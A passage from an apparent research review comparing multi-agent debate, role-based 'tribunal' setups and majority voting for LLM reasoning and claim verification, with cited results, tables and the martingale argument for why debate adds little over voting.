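The vote and the corrected judge differed by one claim in the number they got right, and they used similar amounts of computation. Each improved on the 9B judge by only about three points, and the 95% interval for the certificates' gain extended to zero. Reordering the passages and voting changed whether the result was right on 8% of claims.

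The Tribunal did worse alone because it abstained so often. The 9B version abstained on 132 claims, including 63 that the single judge had decided correctly. Other assignments of models to the roles left the total between 153 and 164. Some abstentions came from the code's rules. One claim put tourism at 24% of Kenya's GDP, and three passages gave 10%, 10.9% and 8.2%. In the 27B hearing, both proposers quoted these figures and the Auditor agreed that they refuted the claim, but a rule required the claim itself to state the time period of any numerical comparison. All six versions of the Tribunal abstained, while three of the single judges correctly refuted the claim.

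The Tribunal was also poor at reporting contradictions in the evidence. Of the 45 claims in the sample with conflicting evidence, the 9B judge identified seven and no Tribunal identified any. Only two of the 958 certificates reported a conflict, even though every hearing had a role assigned to look for counterevidence. Reporting a conflict requires the Auditor to accept findings on both sides, which it almost never did.

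Certificates were right in 77% to 81% of cases, depending on which models filled the roles. The 9B certificates corrected 16 of the judge's wrong verdicts and overturned seven right ones. Across all six versions, certificates overturned 3.8% to 5.1% of correct verdicts, above the 2% limit the researchers had set in advance. The 27B judge improved the most, gaining ten points, which brought it to 186 correct verdicts. The 9B judge had reached the same number alone, taking 46 seconds per claim.

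The larger judge did badly mainly because it was stricter. For example, one claim named two men jailed for throwing bacon at a mosque. A passage described the crime and the jail sentence without the names, and the 27B judge answered that there wasn't enough information. Its prompt did ask for evidence of the whole claim. The researchers had developed that prompt with the 9B model, which may have favoured the smaller judge, so the result is weak evidence against larger models in general.

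The choice of Auditor affected the verdicts more than the choice of proposers. Switching the proposers between 9B and 27B changed the correctness of 8% to 10% of verdicts, while switching the Auditor changed 19% to 20%. Another version used a Nemotron model as the Challenger with no visible harm to the results, although that model had judged only 99 claims correctly by itself. The Tribunal behaved much like a second judge that reads one quotation at a time. Pavlíček and colleagues hadn't predicted this, so it needs a fresh test, but it fits the earlier suspicion that Judgment-of-Thought's performance came mostly from using GPT-4o as the judge.

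Using an Auditor from another model family didn't reduce shared error either. As single judges, the 27B Qwen model and Google's Gemma 4 31B were both wrong on 124 claims and gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them. The two sizes of Qwen agreed less often when both were wrong, giving the same verdict on 65 of 88 claims. Builders would do better to compare two models' errors than to assume that models from different developers make different mistakes.

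### One model against five teams

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, counted only thinking tokens, the text a model writes while reasoning. Teams could therefore read each other's messages at no charge. The questions came from FRAMES and MuSiQue, two sets that require linking several facts, and each method had a cap of between 100 and 10,000 thinking tokens per question. A single call could use the whole cap, while five team designs had to divide it:

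- **Sequential:** a planner sets out steps, workers complete them in turn, and an aggregator writes the answer.
- **Subtask-parallel:** workers solve separate parts of the question at the same time.
- **Parallel roles:** two solvers, a fact extractor and a skeptic each work on the whole question.
- **Debate:** two debaters answer, each answer gets a critique and a correction, and a judge picks one.
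- **Ensemble:** several workers answer independently and a judge picks one.

These are average accuracies in percent over both question sets and four models: Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 distillation, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Cap | Single call | Sequential | Subtask-parallel | Parallel roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 32.2 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
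| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 34.2 | 36.5 | 38.0 | 31.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 36.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 38.3 | 39.8 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 39.6 | 41.7 | 42.0 | 41.1 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 39.9 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

The middle rows are the fairest test. At a cap of 100 tokens the models barely reason, and more than half of debate's lead comes from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which used over 300 tokens in debates and 84 in the single call. At the highest caps the teams nearly catch up with the single call, but only by using many more tokens. With a cap of 10,000, Qwen averaged 1,462 thinking tokens per MuSiQue question when it worked alone and 4,465 when it debated. With a cap of 1,000, it used almost the same number either way, and the single call scored 26.0% while debate scored 22.4%.

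Tran and Kiela's summary omits an exception, Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue. With a cap of 1,000 thinking tokens, debate scored 44.4%, compared with 41.3% for the single call and 41.4% for a version prompted to think longer. The exception matters because this was the strongest model in the main comparison, but its token budgets are unreliable. Debate used fewer thinking tokens than the single call according to Google's interface (661 against 816), but nearly twice as many when measured by the length of the visible reasoning. Several of the published 95% intervals also exclude their own scores, which is a reason not to rely on differences of a point or two.

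The debate was also limited because the prompts told debaters and critics to output only an answer. The judge chose between two short answers without reading an argument for either. A prosecutor's objection could change the other side's answer but couldn't persuade the judge. The results are therefore better evidence about splitting a reasoning budget than about whether a judge benefits from hearing both sides.

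Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical argument. If Y is the right answer, C is everything in the single model's context, and M is the messages that a team writes from C, then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

This inequality means that the messages can't contain more information about the answer than the context C does, so an ideal reader would do at least as well with C as with the messages. Language models aren't ideal readers, so arguing might help a model use information it already has, as any extra computation might. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi makes this point about a similar theorem, which doesn't establish whether debate or voting works better with the same number of tokens.

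The theory suggests that teams could outperform a single model when that model can't use its context properly. To test this, Tran and Kiela damaged the text in several ways and compared Qwen alone with the sequential team, at a cap of 1,000. When they replaced 70% of the tokens with random ones, the team scored 22.5% and Qwen alone scored 20.0%. When they masked 70%, the scores were 23.1% and 22.0%. Qwen alone scored higher when they replaced or masked only 30%, and also when they added up to 30 irrelevant sentences.

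The appendix explains that the experiment damaged the model's own reasoning trace just before the model wrote its answer. The sequential team was protected because each worker passed on a short written result that the damage didn't touch. The experiment shows that written intermediate results can survive a corrupted trace, but not that roles help with noisy documents. It also didn't test whether a prosecutor would help with misleading sources, because the sequential team had no prosecutor.

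### A small lead for debate

Pavlíček and colleagues cite an opposing result from a student research workshop paper by Wunderlich and colleagues. Wunderlich and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and varied the number of samples, agents and rounds. A single chain of thought scored 64.3%. With up to about 20 times that running time, the best vote (ten samples) scored 68.7% and the best debate (four agents, two rounds) scored 70.0%.

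The difference of 1.3 points is 13 questions, and each score has an uncertainty of about plus or minus three points. Each score is also the best of several settings, chosen on the same questions, which favors whichever method had more settings to try. Wunderlich and colleagues put more weight on the overall pattern across settings, in which debate was usually more efficient than voting if it had more agents than rounds. Extra rounds made no noticeable difference with more than two agents and lowered accuracy with two.

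The debaters were identical copies that revised their answers and then voted, with no prosecutor or judge. Mixture-of-agents involves even less arguing and did better still, scoring 71.4%. In this method, several copies write drafts, a new layer of copies reads all the drafts and writes improved ones, and a final call merges them. Any benefit from reading other attempts may therefore not depend on opposition. A model asked to criticise and refine its own answer scored below a single chain of thought.

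Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found the opposite result on the same benchmark with another open model, where debate scored 1.5 points below a vote that used the same number of tokens. The two results conflict less than they appear to, because reading uses so little of a running-time budget. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) describes the same trade-off over a wider range. At equal token budgets, voting matched or beat debate in 93% of 980 combinations of settings, and debate was significantly ahead in only 0.5%. Voting's advantage was largest at small budgets and almost disappeared at large ones. For someone who pays mostly for generated text and has a large budget, the choice between debate and voting makes little difference to accuracy.

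Choosing a better model made far more difference than changing how the calls were arranged. Every arrangement of the 8-billion-parameter Llama scored below 53% on these questions, well below a single call to the larger version.

### Where roles may earn their cost

Abstaining can be valuable when a wrong verdict does more harm than no verdict. The Tribunal abstained often, but its certificates were right only slightly more often than the 9B judge's definite verdicts (78% against 75%). The 27B judge's definite verdicts were right 81% of the time, and it used less than a quarter of the Tribunal's tokens. Pavlíček and colleagues also removed the relevant evidence and left only passages written for other claims. The 9B judge still gave a definite verdict on 43 of the 300 claims, and the 9B Tribunal on 38. Using a 27B Auditor reduced the Tribunal's count to 25, but the 27B judge alone gave only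 21, so most of the caution came from the choice of model.

A better reason to hold a hearing is the record it leaves. A vote of five returns a verdict and a count, whereas a certificate lists the quotations that led to the verdict. Those quotations can expose an error that the system missed. For the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, one of the unrelated passages mentioned a prank website called React 365. Both proposers quoted it as refuting the claim, the 9B Auditor agreed, and the code issued a certificate because the quotation was real. A person would see the mistake immediately. But nobody has measured how often readers of these certificates catch such mistakes, and in an earlier trial two of the three verdicts that the Tribunal corrected rested on faulty reasoning.

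Roles may also help when each one has different work to do. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) describes a system that checks whether practice tasks for web-browsing agents are feasible. Each follow-up check looks for the kinds of defect that an earlier finding makes likely. With nearly the same number of tokens as a single checking model, the system raised the share of feasible tasks from 70.4% to 87.4%. A general critic did less well in *Allocation, Not Volume*, which tested ways of forecasting 228 events. A predictor paired with a critic was right on 76.8% of them at $1.67 per question. A coordinator that decided where to direct effort was right on 80.7%, only nine more events, at $0.18 per question.

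A system could save computation by holding a debate only when it is likely to help, but it would have to predict this in advance. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) tried to do so from three initial votes. In that study, the votes helped identify questions on which a debate would do no harm, but not those on which it would help.

These comparisons can't settle what roles would do for frontier models. Wunderlich and colleagues used models that don't produce long reasoning traces, and Pavlíček and colleagues switched reasoning off. Tran and Kiela ran Gemini 3 Pro Preview without a cap, and it scored 49.1% alone and 48.9% as a sequential team, but they didn't test it in a debate. None of these researchers counted contradictions in the reasoning, so methods that tied on accuracy could still have differed in consistency.

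Nearly all of the tasks also had short answers that a program could compare. Majority voting doesn't work for legal briefs or software designs, because no two drafts will match. For such work, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends a baseline in which the model writes several independent drafts, and one further call reads them all and produces the final version. A fair test of a prosecutor and defender on open-ended work would compare them with this simpler method, using the same number of tokens for each.

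## Why arguing may add little to voting

With similar amounts of computation, the debates in the previous section rarely did much better than a majority vote. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) offers a mathematical explanation. In the paper's model, exchanging answers changes individual debaters' beliefs but doesn't, on average, make them more likely to be right, so any gain over a single answer comes from counting votes.

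### Why the average belief stays the same

Choi and colleagues represent a debater's belief as a set of weights, one for each possible answer. The debater gives each answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the total weight. After reading its peers' answers, the debater adds 1 to each answer's weight for every peer that gave that answer.

Suppose a debater has a weight of 2 on the right answer and 1 on a wrong one, so its belief in the right answer is 2/3. It reads one answer from a peer with the same weights, which is right with probability 2/3. A right answer raises the debater's belief to 3/4, and a wrong one lowers it to 2/4. The expected belief is

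(2/3)(3/4) + (1/3)(2/4) = 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3

Suppose a debater and its peers each put a probability of 2/3 on the right answer. The debater will see right answers twice as often as wrong ones, but each right answer moves its belief only half as far, so its expected belief stays at 2/3. The same holds for any number of peers. If a debater has belief p and total weight s, and reads n answers from peers whose average belief is also p, its expected belief is (ps + np)/(s + n), which equals p. The belief is therefore a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value.

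The result depends on the peers being, on average, as likely to be right as the debater. If the peer in the example were right 80% of the time, the debater's expected belief would rise to 0.70. But the peer would also read the debater's weaker answers, which would lower the peer's own expected belief.

A vote after the debate can even be less accurate than one before it. If three debaters each start with a weight of 2 on the right answer and 1 on the wrong one, a majority of their first answers is right 74.1% of the time. Suppose each then adds all three answers, including its own, to its weights and answers again. Each is still right two-thirds of the time on average, but the new majority is right only 72.4% of the time, because all three have moved in the same direction.

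### What a vote gains

If three independent answers are each right 70% of the time, the probability that at least two are right is

0.7³ + 3(0.7²)(0.3) = 0.343 + 0.441 = 78.4%

If each answer is right 70% of the time and the answers are independent, a majority vote of five is right 83.7% of the time. If the answers are always right or wrong together, the vote is still right only 70% of the time. If three answers are identical half the time and independent otherwise, the vote is right 74.2% of the time.

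Choi and colleagues prove that if the right answer is the most likely one, even with a probability below one half, its chance of winning an independent vote approaches 1 as the number of voters grows. If a wrong answer is the most likely, extra voters make the error more certain. The guarantee is weak for small groups, however. For five voters who are each right 70% of the time, the paper's simplest formula guarantees only a 33% chance of a correct majority, while the actual chance is 83.7%.

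### Five debaters on seven tests

Choi and colleagues gave five copies of a small model questions in arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, formal logic, sentence completion and common sense, along with pairs of replies to compare for helpfulness and harmlessness. These are the average scores in percent:

| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 72.1 | 62.0 |
| Vote of five | 76.9 | 72.4 |
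| All debaters read each other, two rounds | 73.8 | 69.3 |
| All debaters read each other, five rounds | 70.5 | 67.6 |
| Each debater reads only some others, two rounds | 73.3 | 69.9 |
| A central model merges the answers, two rounds | 65.5 | 60.9 |

Voting had the highest average score with both models, but with Qwen its lead over the two-round debate came from mathematics. On arithmetic, voting scored 99%, a single answer 81.4%, and the debate 76%. On the five tests outside mathematics, the debate averaged 1.3 points higher than voting. With Llama, voting led by 1.4 points on those five tests.

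Voting suits arithmetic because wrong sums tend to differ from one another, so the right answer can win with only two votes out of five. It helps much less with sentence completion, where Qwen alone scored 78.8% and the vote scored 80.3%. If the five answers had been independent, each with a 78.8% chance of being right, the vote would have scored at least 93%. The model must have made many of the same mistakes every time, and a larger vote wouldn't have removed them.

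Choi and colleagues also checked whether the debaters' average accuracy stayed level, as the martingale predicts. Over five rounds, Qwen's average barely changed on sentence completion, from 79.0% to 78.7%, but fell from 49.4% to 40.5% on formal logic. The published averages seem to start after the first exchange, because the arithmetic series begins at 54.0% although the same model alone scored 81.4%. The first exchange therefore appears to have lowered accuracy considerably, which the theory doesn't predict. One possible cause is the limit of 512 tokens per response, which may have cut off debaters that discussed the other answers before calculating.

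Whether debate or voting scored higher also depended on how answers were extracted from the models' text. With an extraction rule from earlier work by Du and colleagues, debate scored 75.3% on school mathematics, compared with 67.0% for voting. When Choi and colleagues told the models to put the answer in a fixed format, voting led with 94.0% to debate's 88.7%. Some early gains for debate may therefore come from software that failed to find correct answers in the text.

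In extra tests with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen and with GPT-4, voting and full debate scored within about 1.5 points of each other. When the debaters had different personas, such as doctor and programmer, debate scored slightly higher than voting on medicine, 84.2% against 82.4%, a difference of five questions out of 272.

The researchers used the answer key to test how well debate could work if debaters never abandoned a right answer. Qwen's average after five rounds rose to 82.9%, six points above the vote. Without the key, they tried making debaters keep or adopt the majority answer. That brought the two-round average to about 76%, still slightly below the vote.

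### Where the assumptions can fail

| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Only a peer's answer matters, not its argument | A sound proof may persuade where a bare answer wouldn't, and so may a fluent mistake |
| Debaters start with equal beliefs and read the same answers | Different models have different strengths, and debaters arranged in a ring read different neighbours |
| Every answer adds the same weight | A model may respond more to answers that are confident, popular or near the end of its prompt |
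| Belief moves in proportion to the count | A model may switch entirely to the majority or ignore its peers |
| All debaters answer at the same time | Speaking in turn, or adding a summariser, changes what each one reads |
| In a vote, answers are independent and the right one is the most likely | Copies of a model share errors, and a misconception can be the most common answer |

When an assumption fails, the theorem no longer shows that debate is neutral. That doesn't mean debate helps, since most of these failures could move beliefs in either direction.

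### Confidence and a more varied start

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, let confident answers add more weight. Suppose debaters are surer when they are right, so that a right answer adds 2 and a wrong one adds 1. In the earlier example, the expected belief becomes

(2/3)(4/5) + (1/3)(2/4) = 0.70

If the wrong answers carry the extra weight, it falls to 0.63. If debaters are equally overconfident in right and wrong answers, both add 2 and the result is 2/3 again. Debate therefore helps only when debaters are more confident in right answers than in wrong ones.

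Zhu and colleagues trained small Qwen and Llama models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 and to use other debaters' ratings. The training rewarded right answers and confidence that matched accuracy, while a control version's training rewarded only right answers. When both started from varied answers, the version trained on confidence scored higher in 15 of 16 combinations of model and test, by 1.6 points on average. Without the varied start, it also beat a plain vote by 1.5 to 6.2 points on two tests left out of training. A vote among copies of the trained model would be a fairer baseline, because the training may have improved individual answers too.

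For the varied start, the researchers sampled ten responses and picked five with as many different answers among them as possible. The share of Llama debates in which at least one debater started with the right answer rose from 74.2% to 90.3%. Even so, the debates scored below an ordinary vote in 5 of the 16 combinations, including the full MMLU exam with both models, though the vote used only five samples and the debaters' starting answers were chosen from ten.

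Choosing answers for variety can weaken a correct majority. If eight of ten answers are right and the other two are wrong in different ways, the selected five include both wrong answers and only three right ones. Zhu and colleagues' proof that a varied start helps assumes that debates succeed at least as often when they begin with more distinct answers. That assumption may not hold on easy questions. In ordinary debates, the correlation between initial variety and the gain from debating was only 0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama.

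### When one right answer can win

Debate can beat voting if one good argument outweighs several bad ones. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) takes the conditions for this from a theory by Hu and colleagues (2025). At least one debater must start with a response that fits the true explanation better than it fits any rival, and the others must give that response weight because of this fit. The theory also assumes that responses are independent once the underlying explanation is fixed, an assumption that shared errors could violate.

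Yoa and colleagues use these conditions to decide when to debate. A leader answers alone and stops if its token probabilities show little uncertainty. Otherwise, it hears an adversarial check and revises its answer, then consults a supporter and perhaps an expert if it is still unsure. Their theorem puts the minimum gain over the leader's first answer at

P(leader is unsure) × ρ × δ

where ρ is the minimum chance that a consulted peer supplies a right answer of the required kind, and δ is the minimum improvement from reading it. With values of 30%, 50% and 20 percentage points, the gain is at least three points.

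The theorem assumes a positive δ, meaning that models improve when they read a right answer, but much of the dispute is about whether they do. It also assumes that consulting peers does no harm on average when none of them is right, and it compares the method with a single answer rather than a vote. The researchers also show that unequal roles break the symmetry behind the martingale, which removes the reason to expect no gain but does not establish that there is one.

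In tests with Gemini 2.0 Flash on 500 mathematics problems, the leader's method scored 87.2% with about 1,100 tokens per question. A vote of seven scored 86.4% with 5,200, and an ordinary debate scored 74.8% with 11,800. The method beat the vote by four questions, so its saving in computation is more convincing than its gain in accuracy. When five runs of the method were combined by vote, they scored 88.0% and used about as many tokens as the plain vote.

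### Two advocates and a judge

The martingale applies to debaters with equal roles who revise their answers, so it doesn't cover fixed opposing roles with a separate judge. Because advocates argue whichever side they are assigned, counting their answers as votes would mislead the judge. For example, suppose a judge starts with a weight of 2 on the right answer and 1 on the wrong one, then adds 1 to each after hearing an advocate for each side. The weights become 3 and 2, so the judge's belief in the right answer always falls from 2/3 to 3/5.

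To be useful, a judge has to weigh the arguments and ignore the vote count, a step the model leaves out. Suppose the true side's argument looks stronger to the judge 80% of the time, regardless of the judge's first answer. A judge that follows the stronger argument is then right 80% of the time, compared with 66.7% for its own first answer and 74.1% for a majority vote of three such answers. If the true side's argument looks stronger only 60% of the time, the judge would do better to keep its first answer.

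The central model was the closest thing to a judge in Choi and colleagues' experiments, and it had the lowest averages in the table. But it merged answers from peer models rather than choosing between two assigned sides. The theorem also covers only accuracy, not contradictions in the reasoning.

### A puzzle where debate helped

*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025), a controlled study, found gains from debate far too large for a martingale to explain. It used puzzles in which each character is a knight who tells the truth, a knave who lies or a spy who may do either. Three models each proposed a full solution, then argued about one character at a time. After each argument, every model could revise its view of that character. The models' votes on each character determined the final solution, and a stronger model broke ties.

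| Characters in the puzzle | Vote on first proposals | Vote after debate | Average model, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17.3% | 69.3% | 35.3% → 77.1% |
| 6 | 6.0% | 46.7% | 27.1% → 55.6% |
| 8 | 3.3% | 36.0% | 22.7% → 44.9% |

A model can check a solution to these puzzles against every statement, so a good objection is easier to recognise than in a medical or common-sense question. But the procedure also makes each model examine the characters one by one. On a four-character puzzle, each model writes about ten responses, compared with one for the baseline. The study doesn't show how much a single model would gain from checking the characters in the same order without opponents.

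A regression on 745 puzzle results found that accuracy before the debate was the best predictor of accuracy afterwards. Larger teams also did better, but the fourth member was always the strongest model available, so that model's strength may explain the improvement better than team size. Going through the characters a second time, changing the order of discussion and showing confidence scores had no significant effect. The confidence result fits Zhu and colleagues' view that models need training before they can use such scores well.

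### Joining the majority

If every debater in the minority joins the majority, the debate returns the same answer as a vote held at the start. To beat that vote, debaters must overturn more wrong majorities than right ones. If the vote is right 78.4% of the time, right majorities are about 3.6 times as common as wrong ones, so debaters must be more than 3.6 times as likely to overturn a wrong majority as a right one.

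Wu and colleagues found that models starting in a correct majority kept the right answer more than 97% of the time. When they started in a wrong majority, Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected itself in 34.4% of cases and GPT-5 mini in 30.0%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in only 3.6%. Debate could improve on voting if whole groups corrected themselves at rates like the first two. Conformity may not fully explain the lowest rate, since a weak model might fail to correct its wrong answer even without seeing other models' answers.

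In *Group Perspective Matters*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2026) study blind conformity, in which a minority drops its own reasoning to match the majority. They argue that passing on only confident answers can make this worse, because models are often confident when they are wrong. In data from Yoa and colleagues, however, more confident answers to mathematics problems were more likely to be right. Answers whose least certain token had a probability of at least 0.99 were right 85.5% of the time, compared with 50.9% when that probability was below 0.50. A filter based on this measure would still pass many errors to the other debaters.

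To address this problem, *Group Perspective Matters* uses a program to measure how similar each pair of models' conclusions and reasoning are after each round. A trained controller then chooses which peers' responses each model reads, and another adjusts how varied the model's next response will be. The paper reports higher accuracy with fewer tokens. But similarity alone can't distinguish a sound consensus from a shared error. The controllers learn from whether final answers are correct, so they might learn when agreement is usually reliable, but not why a particular answer is wrong. Using a different model may not solve the problem either, since the Tribunal's auditor came from another model family and made nearly the same mistakes.

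### Hostile wording, steady answers

Telling models to argue harder may change what they write more than what they conclude. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had groups of two or three recent models discuss 50 opinion questions, with friendly, neutral or hostile instructions for each turn. The friendly instructions asked models to seek common ground, and the hostile ones told them to test each position and not to agree without a substantive reason.

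Depending on the group, models reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of replies under friendly instructions, 65% to 92% under neutral ones, and 10% to 19% under hostile ones. Debate without an adversarial prompt was therefore mostly agreement. A separate model rated the replies without seeing the labels or instructions, and its ratings matched the reported ones in 82% to 92% of cases, which suggests that the disagreement did appear in the text. Even under hostile instructions, copies of one model mostly reported qualified agreement. Groups of models from different developers reported qualified disagreement much more often.

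Models nevertheless ended with the option they had first chosen in 92% to 97% of comparisons. These figures include debates in which the models agreed from the start and had little reason to change. In one such debate, two models rejected the claim that university matters more for boys than for girls. One challenged the other's statements that university suits everyone and is a fundamental right. The second accepted both corrections and rewrote its reasons, but kept its answer. Scoring only the answers would miss this change in reasoning, which is the kind that matters for reducing contradictions.

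Qian's experiment shows that sharp disagreement in a transcript is weak evidence that a model reconsidered its answer. It can't show whether the models should have changed their answers more often, because opinion questions have no answer key. Gemma overreacted to contrary advice in the test by Kumaran and colleagues, so the response to opposition probably depends on both the model and the task.

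### The answer a model reads last

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, changed only the order in which debaters' answers appeared. Their "roles" are positions in that order, not prosecution and defence. When they used the answer key to put right answers last, accuracy rose by up to 24.4 points over ordinary debate, although GPT-4o mini gained only 3 to 4 points. Fixed and random orders didn't differ significantly in accuracy. In the weight model, both results would follow if the last answer counted for more. The extra weight would favour neither side if the last answer was right or wrong by chance, but placing right answers last would have the same effect as well-matched confidence.

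When they had no answer key, Zhang and colleagues put the answer with the most agreement last. The reported gains ranged from about 1 to 10 points, depending on the model and task. This ordering gives the initial majority more influence, so it should help when most debaters are right and do harm when most share an error.

The same bias could affect a judge who reads the prosecutor and defender in a fixed order, because the side that speaks last may gain an advantage unrelated to its argument. Running the judge twice, with the order of the closing statements swapped, would expose this. If the ruling changes, the order is influencing the result, and the system should abstain or gather more evidence.

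## Debate-like reasoning that models learn in training

In every debate described so far, prompts or software assigned the roles. Reasoning models, which developers train to write a long trace before answering, often write objections to their own work without being told to. Adding a prosecutor may only duplicate these objections. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) argues that the traces resemble conversations among several simulated voices, and that the conversation helps the models reason. The evidence comes from a comparison of traces, an intervention inside a model and a training experiment.

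### Questions and objections in reasoning traces

Kim and colleagues compared two reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families on 8,262 problems, mostly in logic, mathematics and science. An AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, counted four behaviours in each trace: asking a question and answering it, shifting to another approach, disagreeing with an earlier idea, and reconciling conflicting views. Reasoning models write much longer traces, so the researchers adjusted for length and compared models on the same problem. These are the differences, in percentage points, in how many traces showed a behaviour more than once:

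| Behaviour | DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3 | QwQ-32B against Qwen-2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | +34.5 | +45.9 |
| Shift of perspective | +21.3 | +37.8 |
| Conflict of perspectives | +1.2 (not significant) | +29.3 |
| Reconciliation | +19.1 | +34.4 |

DeepSeek-R1 therefore questioned itself and changed approach more often than its baseline, but for traces of equal length it didn't clearly disagree with itself more. Such conflict is the behaviour closest to debate. The LessWrong post *a closer look at the societies of thought paper* quotes a summary in which the researchers describe rates "hundreds to thousands of percent higher" than in ordinary chain of thought. This fits some of the raw counts, such as QwQ's 5.27 conflicts per trace against 0.97 for its baseline, but DeepSeek-R1's 3.19 conflicts were only about double DeepSeek-V3's 1.50, even before the adjustment for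 length.

The same counts give a rough idea of how often the models resolve their disagreements. DeepSeek-R1 averaged about six reconciliations for every ten conflicts, and DeepSeek-V3 about four. QwQ averaged about five, and its baseline about four. However, the judge didn't match reconciliations to particular conflicts, and a model can also settle a conflict by dropping one idea instead of reconciling the two.

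Comparing traces can show that models write differently, but not that the difference makes them more accurate. To look for a link with accuracy, Kim and colleagues built a statistical model of the reasoning models' advantage. With the other behaviours held fixed, each extra question and answer was associated with a 0.9-point higher chance of a right answer, and each extra conflict with a 0.6-point lower chance. Difficulty could explain the second result, since hard problems provoke both objections and errors, and the published equations adjust for length but not for the problem. Salimi and colleagues similarly found more backtracking in the middle of traces that ended in wrong answers. Kim and colleagues report a total advantage of 26 points, but the parts they list add up to only 14, so the share due to conversational behaviour is unclear.

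### What counts as a voice

The AI judge also estimated how many voices each trace contained. Its instructions list words such as "wait", "but" and "however" as possible signs of a new perspective, along with a move from calculating to checking. The judge could therefore count one student checking their own sum as two voices.

The judge applied some of the published labels loosely. In one arithmetic trace, a model tried four combinations of numbers and noted each time that the result wasn't 14. The judge counted four conflicts of perspective and four acts of verification in that passage. In another trace, DeepSeek-V3 was rewriting a sentence and remarked that "burning fire" is redundant. The judge found only one perspective there but still recorded a conflict and a reconciliation.

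The judge agreed closely with a human rater on conflicts (0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement), which suggests that both applied the definition in the same way. Kim and colleagues also tested the judge on 1,196 human debates with the speakers' names removed. Its estimates of the number of speakers correlated well with the true numbers (rank correlation 0.86). But every debate had at least two speakers, so the test couldn't show how often the judge mistakes one writer for several. It would have been useful to include essays or worked solutions by single authors.

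### Strengthening a conversational feature

For the intervention, the researchers used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning it learned from the larger model's output. They examined it with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into many features, each ideally tied to a recognisable pattern. They chose one of 32,768 features, which responds to expressions of surprise or realisation, such as "Oh!", and occurs mostly in conversation. They then strengthened this feature at every token while the model solved 1,024 Countdown puzzles, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target.

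Strengthening the feature raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%, while pushing it the other way lowered accuracy to 23.8%. Strengthening it also increased all four conversational behaviours, and the model checked its results about six more times per trace.

In one puzzle, the model had to make 75 from the numbers 46, 54, 52 and 77. With the feature at its normal strength, it wrote a short trace, used numbers it hadn't been given and got the wrong answer. With the feature strengthened, it tried many combinations, repeatedly interrupted itself with "wait", and eventually found (46 + 54) + (52 − 77).

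This experiment shows that the feature affects accuracy, which the comparison of traces couldn't show. The reason is less clear, because trying more combinations helps in Countdown, and in the example the altered model searched for much longer. Kim and colleagues adjusted for length when they counted behaviours, but not when they reported the two main accuracy figures. A fair test would let the unaltered model write as much text as the altered one, or make several attempts.

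The control experiment also suggests that conversation in general has a modest effect. Strengthening a random conversational feature raised accuracy by only 4.2 points more than strengthening a random non-conversational one. Most of the 27.7-point gain therefore seems specific to the surprise feature, perhaps because surprise leads the model to re-examine what it just wrote.

*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026), a later essay by members of the team, says that conversational structure "causally accounts for" reasoning models' advantage on hard tasks. The intervention doesn't support such a broad claim, because it altered a small distilled model on one kind of arithmetic puzzle and didn't alter DeepSeek-R1 or QwQ. The original paper also credits conversational behaviours and social roles with a substantial part of the advantage, but suggests only that the social structure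 might play a part in how models find solutions.

Kim and colleagues also looked inside the model for signs of different voices. When they strengthened the surprise feature, a wider range of features related to personality and expertise became active, even after they adjusted for length. But the AI that sorted the features had classed 15,436 of them, nearly half, as expertise, including features for equations and numerical operations. The personality group included a feature for gambling and casinos. A model trying a wider variety of calculations could activate many of these features without simulating any experts.

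Some traces therefore read like several voices, but there is only weak evidence that the model's computation works that way. The same weights produce every sentence, whether it proposes a step or objects to one. Kim and colleagues decline to say whether a trace is a discussion among simulated people or one mind simulating such a discussion.

### Learning from dialogue or monologue

To test where debate-like reasoning comes from, the researchers took a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with no instruction training and rewarded it for solving Countdown puzzles, with a small extra reward for using the right format. Over 250 training steps, accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%. Questions and conflicts became more common in the model's reasoning although the reward didn't favour them, while reconciliation hardly increased. Rewarding accuracy can therefore produce text that looks like debate,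 at least to a judge that counts a rejected sum as a conflict.

To test whether such text helps a model learn, Kim and colleagues first trained some models on 500 dialogues in which two to four characters with different personalities worked towards a correct answer. They trained other models on monologues that solved the same problems correctly. They then trained all the models with the same rewards for accuracy.

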